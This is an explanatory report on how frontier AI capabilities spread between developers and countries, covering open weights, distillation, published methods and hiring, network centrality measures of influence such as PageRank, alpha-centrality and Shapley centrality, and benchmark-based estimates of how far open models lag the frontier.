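# Who spreads frontier AI capabilities among developers and countries

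## What spreads, by which routes, and what it means to drive the spread

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models first, and other developers reach similar ability some months later. Researchers call this process diffusion. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any released model has reached at a given date, and another developer's lag is the time it takes to reach that level. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Governments that restrict chip exports and companies that decide whether to publish a model both act on beliefs about who drives diffusion, though they rarely state them.

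A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and outsiders can only send it requests. A competitor who wants the same ability can try to obtain the weights, the model's outputs, a published account of the method, or unwritten know-how.

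### Non-rival and excludable goods

How easily each of these spreads beyond its owner depends on two properties economists use to classify goods, rivalry and excludability. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls a good rival if one party's use of it precludes another's, and non-rival if one party's use leaves no less for others. His example of a non-rival good is a design for a new product, which any number of factories can work from. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. His example is the code of a computer program, which an owner can protect by law or by encryption. A good can have one property without the other. Code is excludable but non-rival, while a parking space at a shopping centre is rival but, in practice, hard to exclude anyone from, because policing it costs more than the space is worth.

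Romer writes a firm's output as F(A, X), where A stands for the non-rival inputs, such as designs, and X for the rival ones, such as factories and workers. To multiply its output by λ the firm multiplies only X, since one design serves every factory:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

In AI, A would be the weights or the training method, and X would be the chips, electricity and engineers. A developer who obtains a competitor's weights or training method gets all of it at almost no cost, but doesn't get the competitor's chips, electricity or engineers.

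### The four things that spread

Weights are files that spread when a developer posts them on a site such as Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, or when someone leaks or steals them. Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists theft and leaks alongside open publication and replication as ways AI technology spreads. A developer can keep others from using its weights only as long as its security holds. Once it publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, and the developer can control their use only through the licence. Meta requires any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to Meta's open Muse Spark model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which has no such revenue limit. A licence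 like Meta's probably does a good deal to shape who resells the model but very little to stop a distant laboratory from studying the weights.

Outputs are whatever a model returns to its users, such as answers, code and worked solutions. Anyone with an account can collect them and use them to train another model, which the industry calls distillation. The provider can refuse to sell to some people, or even shut down the service. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for every user in 2026 after a US directive barred foreign nationals from them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool* (2026). But outputs are partly excludable at best, because a company that earns its money by selling them cannot withhold them from everybody, and a customer who saves the answers to train a competitor looks much like one who only reads them.

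Published methods are papers, technical reports and source code. Declining to publish is about the only control a developer has, because anyone can read a published method, including competitors with more chips than the developer. Some developers publish a lot. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. In October DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its models. Brand and Lambert (2026), who follow open models closely, wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that they had not seen a leading laboratory share such an internal tool before.

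A paper alone doesn't give other developers everything they need to reproduce a model. According to the dates in Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's work, Meta's open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. But copying can be faster, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

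Papers leave out some know-how, such as which experiments failed or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. It spreads when people change jobs and when they talk. Romer's framework treats a skill differently from a design. He points out that the ability to add is rival, because the person who has it can be in only one place and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for the French developer Mistral takes away working hours as well as knowledge. Employers can bid for those hours, which makes the skill largely excludable. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Gossip fits the framework less well, because once the engineer has told a friend which approach worked, that fact is as easy to copy as anything in a paper.

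### What the recipient has to bring

Chips are a rival good, meaning that a processor training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. They are also very unevenly distributed. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a follower knew every technique behind a new closed model on the day of its launch, it would still have to spend perhaps three months training its own model while the leaders kept advancing.

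Even when anyone can download a model's weights, the hardware needed limits who can run it, and that hardware varies widely between models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. They take up 5.6 terabytes at the common precision of two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than any consumer graphics card can hold. Meta's open Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

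A recipient's own skill also limits what it can use. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so a firm builds it largely through its own research, and one that fails to invest early may be unable to enter a field later. For AI, the term must also include computing power and data, because knowledge alone is not enough to produce a model.

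MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that borrowed ideas do not replace a developer's own research. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, those experiments also give a developer the ability to borrow ideas.

### Originators, relays and rediscovery

An originator is the developer that first demonstrates a capability. A relay passes a capability on in a form that others can reuse, whether or not the relay originated it, and a recipient takes it in. One company can play several of these roles. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* cites Cursor, an American coding startup that revealed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In this case, Moonshot was the relay and Cursor was the recipient. The chipmaker Nvidia is both a recipient and a relay. Brand and Lambert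 point out that its Nemotron models have long relied on DeepSeek's models in training. Nvidia then publishes its own weights and most of its data. Cohen and Levinthal describe a similar role inside firms, where a "gatekeeper" watches outside developments and translates them into terms that colleagues can use. They warn that the gatekeeper's skill is wasted if those colleagues lack the background to follow. The same applies to relays and their recipients.

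Some of what looks like spread is independent work. Two developers who read the same literature and buy similar chips may reach the same result a few months apart, and their release dates would look the same as if one had copied the other. In an intermediate case, which Epoch AI likens to the four-minute mile, developers learn only that another laboratory has made something work, and that leads them to put more effort into it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several developers followed with their own within months. Release dates alone cannot show how much of this was due to copying, encouragement or work already under way.

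### Three meanings of "drives the spread"

"Driving the spread" of a capability can mean that an actor was first, that others reuse its work the most, or that the capability would have spread less or later without it (counterfactual influence). A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ.

Suppose a laboratory named Aster launches a closed model with a new ability in January and publishes nothing about it. Cedar, a small laboratory that has worked on the same problem since the year before, publishes a training method in March, along with a mediocre model that nobody downloads. Birch reads Cedar's paper and releases a good open-weight model in June, which a thousand other developers build on. Dogwood has read the same paper and has a nearly identical open model ready for July. Without the paper, Birch and Dogwood would each have needed another year.

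Cedar made twelve times as much difference to the spread as Birch, measured by how long other developers would have been delayed without each laboratory. Without Cedar, they would have waited until the following June for an open model. Without Birch, they would have built on Dogwood's model and lost a month. Without Aster, Cedar would still have published and the open model would still have arrived in June. A table of launch dates would show only that Aster was first, and a table of downloads would show only that Birch's model is by far the most reused, so neither would reveal Cedar's effect.

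A group can have counterfactual influence even when none of its members does. If a second laboratory had published Cedar's method in the same week, removing either laboratory would not have delayed the spread, but removing both would have delayed it by a year. Counterfactual influence is still the meaning that matters to anyone who wants to slow the spread or speed it up, because it is the only one of the three that concerns what would change.

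### The main developers and what they release

As of December 2026 eleven developers matter most to the question, five of them American and six Chinese.

- Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, and News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* contrasts it and OpenAI with Moonshot on this point.
- OpenAI sells its strongest models only as a service, but in 2025 it released two smaller open-weight models, its first since 2019, as Ruiz and Patel, in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, report.
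- Google keeps its leading Gemini models closed and has published weights for a smaller family, Gemma.
- Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark in October 2026, after a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, in August.
- xAI has opened some older Grok models, but its July 2026 release, which Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) covers, was the code of a programming tool and not the weights of the model behind it.
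- Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept the newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
- DeepSeek publishes its main models under the MIT licence, most recently a version of V4.1 Flash in October 2026.
- Moonshot publishes its flagships, though large companies that resell Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service need a separate agreement.
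- Z.ai, the current name of Zhipu AI, does both: its GLM-5.3 is open-weight, and it announced GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model.
- MiniMax said in August 2026 that it would open-source a new model, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.
- ByteDance keeps its video model, Seedance 2.0, closed.

These policies apply to particular models at particular dates more than to companies, so a relay can stop passing on capabilities with its next launch. In August Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within about a week. Three months later it withheld the successor's weights but offered to release smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, the company then appeared to back away, and by autumn 2026 it was publishing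 weights again. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the Chinese retreat to money, since free models do not pay for data centres. Governments may also intervene. China's commerce ministry has proposed that developers get approval before they share frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert note that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology.

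### Kinds of evidence

Scores on shared tests show when each developer reached a given level. They help establish who was first but are little help with the other two meanings of driving the spread. Evidence of reuse comes from figures on which models people in different countries run, and from hosting sites, which count downloads and often record which model a derivative (a model made by altering another's weights) came from. Evidence of spread through outputs comes from distillation experiments and from companies that accuse competitors of training on their models. Citations help trace the spread of methods, and job changes provide weaker evidence of the spread of know-how. Case histories combine several of these kinds of evidence for a single capability.

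Counterfactual influence is the hardest to observe. The closest thing to a test is a case where somebody cut off a source, because researchers can then see what the recipients did next. Network theory can combine many scattered records into one ranking using centrality, a score of an actor's importance based on its position in a web of links. Whether such a score suits goods that people keep when they pass on copies depends on its assumptions about how things move.

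## What network measures of influence assume about copying

A network is a set of nodes and the links between them. To study the spread of AI capabilities, a researcher might take developers as the nodes and draw a link wherever one developer learned something from another. A centrality measure scores each node, and people tend to treat the node with the highest score as the most influential. Hundreds of these measures exist, and they often rank the same nodes differently, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what travels along the links and how.

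The assumed probability that teaching succeeds can change which developer ranks as most influential, even when the links between developers stay the same. Suppose A teaches B, B teaches C, D and E, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. B, the relay, reaches 3p other developers on average. A, the originator, reaches B with probability p and each of C, D and E with probability p², because two attempts in a row must succeed. A's average is therefore p + 3p². At p = 0.5, B reaches 1.5 developers and A reaches 1.25. At p = 0.8, B reaches 2.4 and A reaches 2.72. They tie at p = 2/3, with B ranking first below that value and A ranking first above it.

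Extra recipients make B more influential if it can copy what it holds, but not if it has to divide it. Suppose B splits one unit of something rival, such as a batch of chips, equally among its three recipients. Each gets a third of a unit with probability p, so B passes on p units in total on average. With 300 recipients, the average total would still be p.

### Four standard scores

Degree centrality counts a node's neighbours. Luhtala, Kuikka and Kaski (2025), in *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks, and Cycles*, write it as a share of the neighbours a node could have:

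degree(v) = k / (N − 1)

Here k is the number of neighbours of node v and N is the number of nodes. B is linked to all four other developers and scores 1, while A is linked to only one and scores 1/4. Where links have a direction, researchers count incoming and outgoing links separately. Both methods count only direct links, so A's score leaves out the developers its pupil goes on to teach.

Betweenness centrality counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

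betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

The sum runs over all pairs of other nodes s and t. σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v. The routes from A to C, D and E all pass through B, so B scores 3 and every other developer scores 0. The formula doesn't include the probability p, so betweenness ranks B first even at p = 0.99, when A reaches 3.93 developers and B only 2.97.

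PageRank is the measure Google's search engine originally used to rank web pages. A page collects score from the pages that link to it. The version in Ghosh and Lerman (2010), in *Predicting Influential Users in Online Social Networks*, is:

PageRank(i) = (1 − α) + α Σ PageRank(j) / d(j)

The sum runs over every node j that links to i, and d(j) is the number of links leaving j. Dividing by d(j) splits a node's contribution equally among its outgoing links, so a node with ten of them passes a tenth to each target. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and is usually set near 0.85.

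Alpha-centrality, which the sociologist Phillip Bonacich developed from an older index by Leo Katz, drops that division:

alpha(i) = s(i) + α Σ alpha(j)

The researcher chooses the starting score s(i). Every node j now adds the full α × alpha(j) to the score of each node it links to, however many there are. If s(i) equals α times the number of links arriving at i, the result is the Katz score.

To apply these two formulas to the five developers, we draw each link from learner to teacher, as a web link points from the citing page to the cited one, so score accumulates at the teachers. With α set equal to p, the Katz scores are 3p for B and p + 3p² for A, which equal the average number of developers each one reaches. PageRank puts A and B in the same order as Katz here because each learner has only one teacher. When a learner has several, PageRank divides the learner's score among them, and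 the two measures can rank developers differently.

### Moved or copied, to one or to all

Borgatti (2005) argued in *Centrality and Network Flow* that every popular centrality measure makes implicit assumptions about how traffic moves through a network. He classified traffic by its route and its method of spread. Traffic may follow only shortest routes, paths that never visit a node twice, trails that may revisit a node but never reuse a link, or walks with no restriction. It may spread by transfer, serial replication or broadcast. A parcel moves by transfer, since the sender no longer has it. Gossip spreads by serial replication, since the teller keeps the story and passes a copy to one listener at a time. A post on a social network is a broadcast, which is copied to all followers at once.

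Borgatti simulated different kinds of traffic and recorded how soon and how often it reached each node. The standard formulas fully predicted those results only for the traffic they were designed for, and gave wrong answers for the rest. He also noted that the most common measures don't suit most of the flows researchers care about. Betweenness is the clearest example, and *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* points out that it works for a parcel because the courier knows the destination and the quickest way there. It doesn't suit a virus, which spreads without a set destination or a planned route.

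Several later versions of betweenness relax the assumption about routes. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes flow betweenness, which measures how much of the maximum possible flow between two nodes passes through a third, and a random-walk version, in which traffic moves at random and can take any route. Neither represents copying well, because a random walker is in only one place at a time and a flow that splits at a junction is smaller on each branch.

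It is less clear how much these mismatches matter in practice. Bockholt's *Analysis of network flows in complex networks* (2021) compared standard scores with scores based on recorded movements, including air travel and journeys on London's public transport. The overall rankings were surprisingly robust, but some individual nodes ranked very differently. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because she deliberately chose flows for which it seemed reasonable to assume transfer along shortest routes.

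### Why PageRank conserves and alpha-centrality copies

Ghosh and Lerman grouped Borgatti's three methods of spread into two types, conservative and non-conservative. A process is conservative if the total amount in the network stays constant, as it does with transfer. Serial replication and broadcast are non-conservative because every copy adds to the total. They then proved in *Rethinking Centrality* (2012) that PageRank belongs with the conservative processes and alpha-centrality with the non-conservative ones.

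Their proof uses an imaginary society whose members hand money to one another. Let x(0) be the list of what each member has at the start. At every step each member keeps a fraction 1 − α of whatever has just come in and divides the rest equally among the people they link to. After t steps the holdings are:

x(t) = (1 − α) x(0) + α x(t − 1) T

T is a table with the entry 1/d(j) wherever j links to i, and zero elsewhere. Each row of T adds up to 1, because members give away exactly what they do not keep. If the money came to M before the step, it therefore comes to (1 − α)M + αM = M afterwards. In time the holdings stop changing, so x(t) and x(t − 1) are the same list x:

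x = (1 − α) x(0) + α x T

This is the PageRank formula for all nodes at once, with each node starting with one unit. A node's PageRank score is the amount it ends up with when nodes can pass units to each other but cannot create new ones.

Now give every member a printing press. Someone who receives a sum passes a fraction α of it to each neighbour and prints whatever is missing. With L as the plain table of links, which has a 1 wherever j links to i, the holdings become:

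x(t) = x(0) + α x(t − 1) L

If they settle, they satisfy x = x(0) + α x L, which is the formula for alpha-centrality with x(0) as the starting score.

The amounts may not settle, because members who print money and pass it round in circles can make the total grow forever. They settle only if α < 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of L. Roughly, λ₁ is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each additional step. Each round of passing on multiplies the new money by about αλ₁, so it shrinks if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

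Epidemiologists use the same number as a threshold. In a model where people infect their neighbours and also recover, an infection dies out if the infection rate divided by the recovery rate is below 1/λ₁, and reaches a substantial part of the network if it is above. Ghosh and Lerman show that such a process travels 1/(1 − αλ₁) steps on average, where α is the strength of each link. For eleven laboratories that all learn from one another, λ₁ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1. Know-how travels two steps on average if the link strength is 0.05, and ten if it is 0.09. A modest increase in hiring or gossip could therefore have a large effect in a group already near the threshold. The five developers have no threshold, because nothing comes back to A and everything stops after two steps.

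The average number of links can give a wrong estimate of the threshold. On Digg, a news-sharing site that Ghosh and Lerman studied, users had about six links on average, which suggests a threshold of about 0.17, but the threshold in their data was about 0.007. It was lower because very well-connected users keep things circulating that would die out among average users. If the leading AI laboratories hire mostly from one another, know-how could keep circulating among them even though a typical developer has few links.

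### The test on Digg and Twitter

Digg suited the question because its users spread news by copying. A user submitted a link to a story, the submitter's followers saw it, and any follower who voted for it passed it on to their own followers. Ghosh and Lerman collected 3,553 stories from June 2009 with votes from 139,410 people, of whom 69,524 had links to other active users. They measured a submitter's influence by counting how many of the first 100 votes on each story came from the submitter's followers, then averaging across that person's stories. They could then rank the 289 people with at least two usable stories by this measure and by each centrality score.

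| Measure | Correlation with measured influence | Share of the 100 most influential submitters in the measure's own top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-centrality | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Number of followers | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| PageRank | Varies with α | 0.29 |
| Betweenness | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Alpha-centrality did best, as the theory predicts. It passes a follower's full weight to everyone they follow, whereas PageRank divides that weight among them. But someone with more followers has more people who could vote as followers, so the test favours any measure close to a plain follower count. Alpha-centrality's correlation with follower count is 0.91, which probably explains a good part of its lead over betweenness, though not its lead over follower count itself.

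The 2012 study repeated the analysis and added Twitter, using a network of almost 700,000 users and 36 million links from October 2010. After removing apparent spam, Ghosh and Lerman had only 75 Twitter users to rank. PageRank did better than alpha-centrality on Twitter when α was above 0.4, but on Digg only when α was above 0.85. They also measured influence by the average size of the whole cascade that a post set off, including followers of followers. By this measure, alpha-centrality did better on Digg at every α. On Twitter, both scores were negatively correlated with cascade size, so users with higher scores tended to set off smaller cascades.

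Ghosh and Lerman concluded that alpha-centrality is not clearly superior overall and that news spreads in a more complicated way than a simple epidemic. Small numbers and the spam filter may also have affected the results. The Digg result is decent evidence that a measure that assumes copying suits a process that works by copying, but the Twitter result suggests that knowing something spreads by copying is not enough to predict who will spread it furthest.

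### A second relay

None of the four scores measures counterfactual influence, which is how much spread would be lost if a node were absent. If a sixth developer, F, learns from A and teaches C, D and E just as B does, and p is 0.8, then the chain from A through B to C works with probability 0.64, and so does the chain through F. Both fail with probability 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.13. C therefore gets the capability with probability 0.87, and on average 2.61 of the three final recipients get it.

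Without B, only F's chain is left, which lowers the average by 0.69 recipients, to 1.92. When B was the only relay, removing it lowered the average from 1.92 to zero. By this measure, B's importance has fallen by almost two-thirds, although B does the same thing as before and still reaches 2.4 developers.

B's Katz score does not change either, while A's rises to 2p + 6p², or 5.44, even though there are only five other developers and A's true average is 4.21. The score is too high because Katz counts a second copy of the same knowledge as fully as the first, though a recipient who already has a method gains little from hearing it again. The second relay does lower B's betweenness, from 3 to 1.5, because B now lies on only half of the shortest routes. It also lowers B's PageRank, because C, D and E each divide their weight between two teachers. But neither drop matches the real loss in value.

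Betweenness can also understate influence. If F is removed again and A publishes its weights, C, D and E can learn from A directly as well as through B. The shortest routes then bypass B, so its betweenness is zero. But direct learning fails one time in five, and B then provides a second chance, so removing B would still reduce the expected number of recipients by 0.38. In AI, B might be a company that publishes a compressed version of A's model with good instructions.

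Luhtala and colleagues propose a version of betweenness that comes closer to the counterfactual question. They add up the probability of influence between every pair of nodes, then delete one node with its links and add up the probabilities again. Their model allows copying and counts longer routes as well as the shortest. The difference between the two totals also includes what the deleted node itself would have learned, which a policymaker might want to leave out.

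### Measures built on a model of spread

Another approach is to choose the model of spread first and derive the score from it. *Interplay between Social Influence and Network Centrality* (Chen and Teng, 2016) does this with models such as the independent cascade. In this model, some nodes start out active, meaning they have the idea or capability. Each newly active node gets one chance to activate each of its neighbours, with a probability that can differ from link to link, and the process stops when a round activates no new nodes. The influence spread σ(S) of a starting group S is the expected number of active nodes at the end, including those in S.

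The single-node influence of a node v, written σ({v}), is its spread when it starts alone. For the original five developers, it is 1 + 3p for B and 1 + p + 3p² for A. These are the averages from the beginning of the section plus one for the starting node, so A and B still tie at p = 2/3.

Shapley centrality also takes account of groups. It borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. The nodes join the starting group one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the amount by which it raises the expected spread when it joins:

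Shapley(v) = average over all orders of [σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S)]

S is the set of nodes that joined before v. The scores always add up to the number of nodes, so the average score is 1. For the five developers, A scores 1 + p/2 + p² and B scores 1 + p − p²/2. They tie at p = 1/3, rather than at 2/3 as they do under single-node influence. Between those values, single-node influence ranks B first and Shapley centrality ranks A first. B loses credit whenever A joined before it and has already reached it, but A never loses credit this way because no other developer can reach it.

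The two measures differ most when a recipient needs several things at once. Suppose one developer publishes a method, another supplies computing power, and a third needs both to build a model. Neither supplier alone enables the third to build it, so each has a single-node influence of 1, the same as a node with no links. Shapley centrality gives each supplier 1.17 and the recipient 0.67. Chen and Teng therefore consider single-node influence unsuitable for models in which a node must be influenced by several others together.

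Shapley centrality still differs from counterfactual influence. When F joins the network at p = 0.8, B's Shapley score falls by about 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26, while the loss from removing B falls by almost two-thirds. In many of the random orders, B joins before A, as though it had the capability from the outset, but a real relay that learned everything from A could not have had it before A. Measuring B's counterfactual influence requires deleting B and running the model again.

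All of these methods need a probability for every link. Chen, Teng and Zhang (2018) stress in *A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality* that the same links imply different relationships under different models of spread, so a map of who is connected to whom is not enough. People inside a network may know some of what the map leaves out. The economics paper *Gossip* used data from 35 Indian villages and found that randomly chosen residents could accurately name the people best placed to spread information. Its benchmark was diffusion centrality, a measure designed for information that people pass on. Asking AI researchers where they first heard of a technique might work similarly, if they were willing to answer.

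### How well AI fits these models

High betweenness does not indicate power over the spread of downloadable weights, although people often read it as power. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) describes betweenness as a measure of mediation, control and brokerage, and White and Borgatti (1994) quote an older account in which the person in the middle "can distort or falsify any information passing through him". But a developer in Brazil that wants Kimi K3 can download it from a public site without asking any earlier user, and if one host removed the files, another could post a copy.

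Gatekeeping is more plausible for paid access, because a provider can cut it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A cloud company that is the only seller of a model in some country would also have control. Neither can take back the answers that customers have saved. Hiring involves both movement and copying. An engineer who changes jobs leaves the old employer, so a company through which most experienced engineers pass has some control over the supply. But the engineer's knowledge is copied, because the old employer's remaining staff still have it.

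Recipients differ far more in chips and skill than the worked network allows, and those below some minimum learn almost nothing through a link. Suppose C has the chips and learns from B with probability 0.8, while D and E mostly lack them and succeed with probability 0.1. B then reaches 1.0 developers on average instead of 2.4, with the same number of links. A relay that publishes a smaller version of a model may help D and E more than the originator did, by giving them one that they can run. Distance in the network also matters. The management scholars Ghosh and Rosenkopf (2015) question the common assumption that knowledge flows freely along network paths, and find friction everywhere when it has to cross several links in succession. Scores that give long chains much weight will tend to overrate originators whose ideas arrive third-hand.

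Independent work that looks like spread is a harder problem, and the Digg study faced a version of it. To rule out luck, Ghosh and Lerman compared voting with drawing balls from an urn that holds one ball for each of 71,367 voters, with the submitter's followers in white. By chance, a submitter with 100 followers should get about 0.14 votes from followers among the first 100. Submitters with at least that many followers got far more, and the probability of this happening by luck was below 5%. But the test doesn't rule out shared taste. People follow those whose taste they share, so some followers would have voted for the story wherever they had found it.

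The same doubt applies to AI. Ten laboratories might be close to the same method, each with a one-in-five chance of finishing in any given month. When one launches, each of the others has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of launching within the next three months, even if it learns nothing from the launch. A researcher who drew a link to every laboratory that launched in those three months would credit the first with about four followers, even though none of them copied it. Ghosh and Lerman could at least argue that a story's quality on Digg did not depend on who submitted it, but the equivalent assumption is hard to defend for AI, where the strongest laboratories pursue the capabilities that everyone else wants too.

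To tell copying from independent work, a researcher needs a different kind of data, not just more of it. The data must include either cases in which similar developers had different access to the source, or traces that independent work would be unlikely to leave, such as a rival model's unusual mistakes.

Many links also go unrecorded. If B secretly trained on the outputs of A's closed model, B looks like the originator and A's apparent reach at p = 0.8 drops from 2.72 to zero. Ghosh and Lerman cite research in which counts of incoming links, and a close relative of alpha-centrality, remained fairly reliable when only a sample of the network was available. That is somewhat reassuring if links go missing at random, but in AI they probably don't, because open releases leave public records while distillation, theft and private conversation mostly leave none. Rankings based on public links will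 therefore tend to favour developers that publish.

No single score can cover every route, and combining different kinds of links in one formula would be a mistake. Some measures are specific to one kind of record, such as the Model Disruption Index and structural virality for the family trees of open models, or a map of people and laboratories for careers. The table matches each route to a general measure of reach or control. To measure a node's counterfactual influence on any route, one should calculate the loss when that node is removed.

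| Route | Type of flow | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | Copied to everyone at once | Single-node influence, with lower probabilities for recipients short of chips or skill |
| Outputs sold through a service | Copied to each customer the provider accepts | Single-node influence for reach; betweenness for sellers that customers cannot avoid |
| Published methods | Copied to everyone at once | Katz score or alpha-centrality, with a correction for repeated copies |
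| Engineers who change jobs | The person moves; the knowledge is copied | Betweenness for the movement of people; single-node influence for the knowledge |
| Conversation | Copied to one listener at a time | Diffusion centrality |
| Chips that recipients need | Moved or divided, with a fixed total | Flow betweenness |
| Several inputs that work only together | Depends on each input | Shapley centrality |

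## Benchmark timing: who reaches a capability first and who follows

Release dates and test scores are public for almost every leading model, whereas nobody has recorded all the links that a network measure needs. These dates and scores are enough to work out who reached a given level first and how long everyone else took. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks such as solving competition maths problems or fixing bugs in real software. A follower's lag is the time from the earliest date on which any leader scored at least as high as the follower to the follower's own release.

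### A worked lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. In Epoch AI's figures from 1 September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scores 157.33. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which reached 158.55 on 5 March, so K3 was 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind. The previous record was 156.22, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February. Because that is slightly below K3's score, counting from that date gives an upper bound of 5.3 months.

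The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The leaders passed the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026, which would put the lag between 2.8 and 7.1 months. This range probably overstates the uncertainty a little, because models take many of the same tests and their errors are partly correlated.

This lag is backward-looking. A government that wants to know how long a new capability will stay exclusive needs the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure until a follower matches the capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in about March 2027. That is a forward lag of 11 months, compared with a backward lag of about five months for K3 in the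 same analysis.

### How ECI combines benchmarks

No model has taken every benchmark, and a plain average would depend on which tests a model happened to take. ECI therefore uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who answered different exam questions. As scaling01 explains, each model has one capability number and each benchmark has two. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is:

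score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together so that the predicted scores match the observed ones as closely as possible. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. The first ten points of capability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, because few hard questions remain. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so ten points is eight or nine months of progress. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance,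 Report Finds* (2026). A gap that small is compatible with a lag of half a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Besides Epoch AI, two government testers publish estimates, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The American figures below come from CAISI (2026), which covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where "cyber" means hacking skill.

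| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on ECI since 2023 | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on ECI since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points, 90% interval 7 to 11) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
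| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models in cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models in cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months is at the optimistic end for the open models, because it uses a lenient rule for catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The gap in points gives a similar lag, since 8 points at 14 points a year is nearly seven months.

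Averaging, by contrast, makes the measured lag longer. Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day and takes the mean, while the government testers compare launch dates. Between open releases, the lag grows by one day every day and drops only when a better open model arrives, so the average is longer than a launch-day lag under the same rule.

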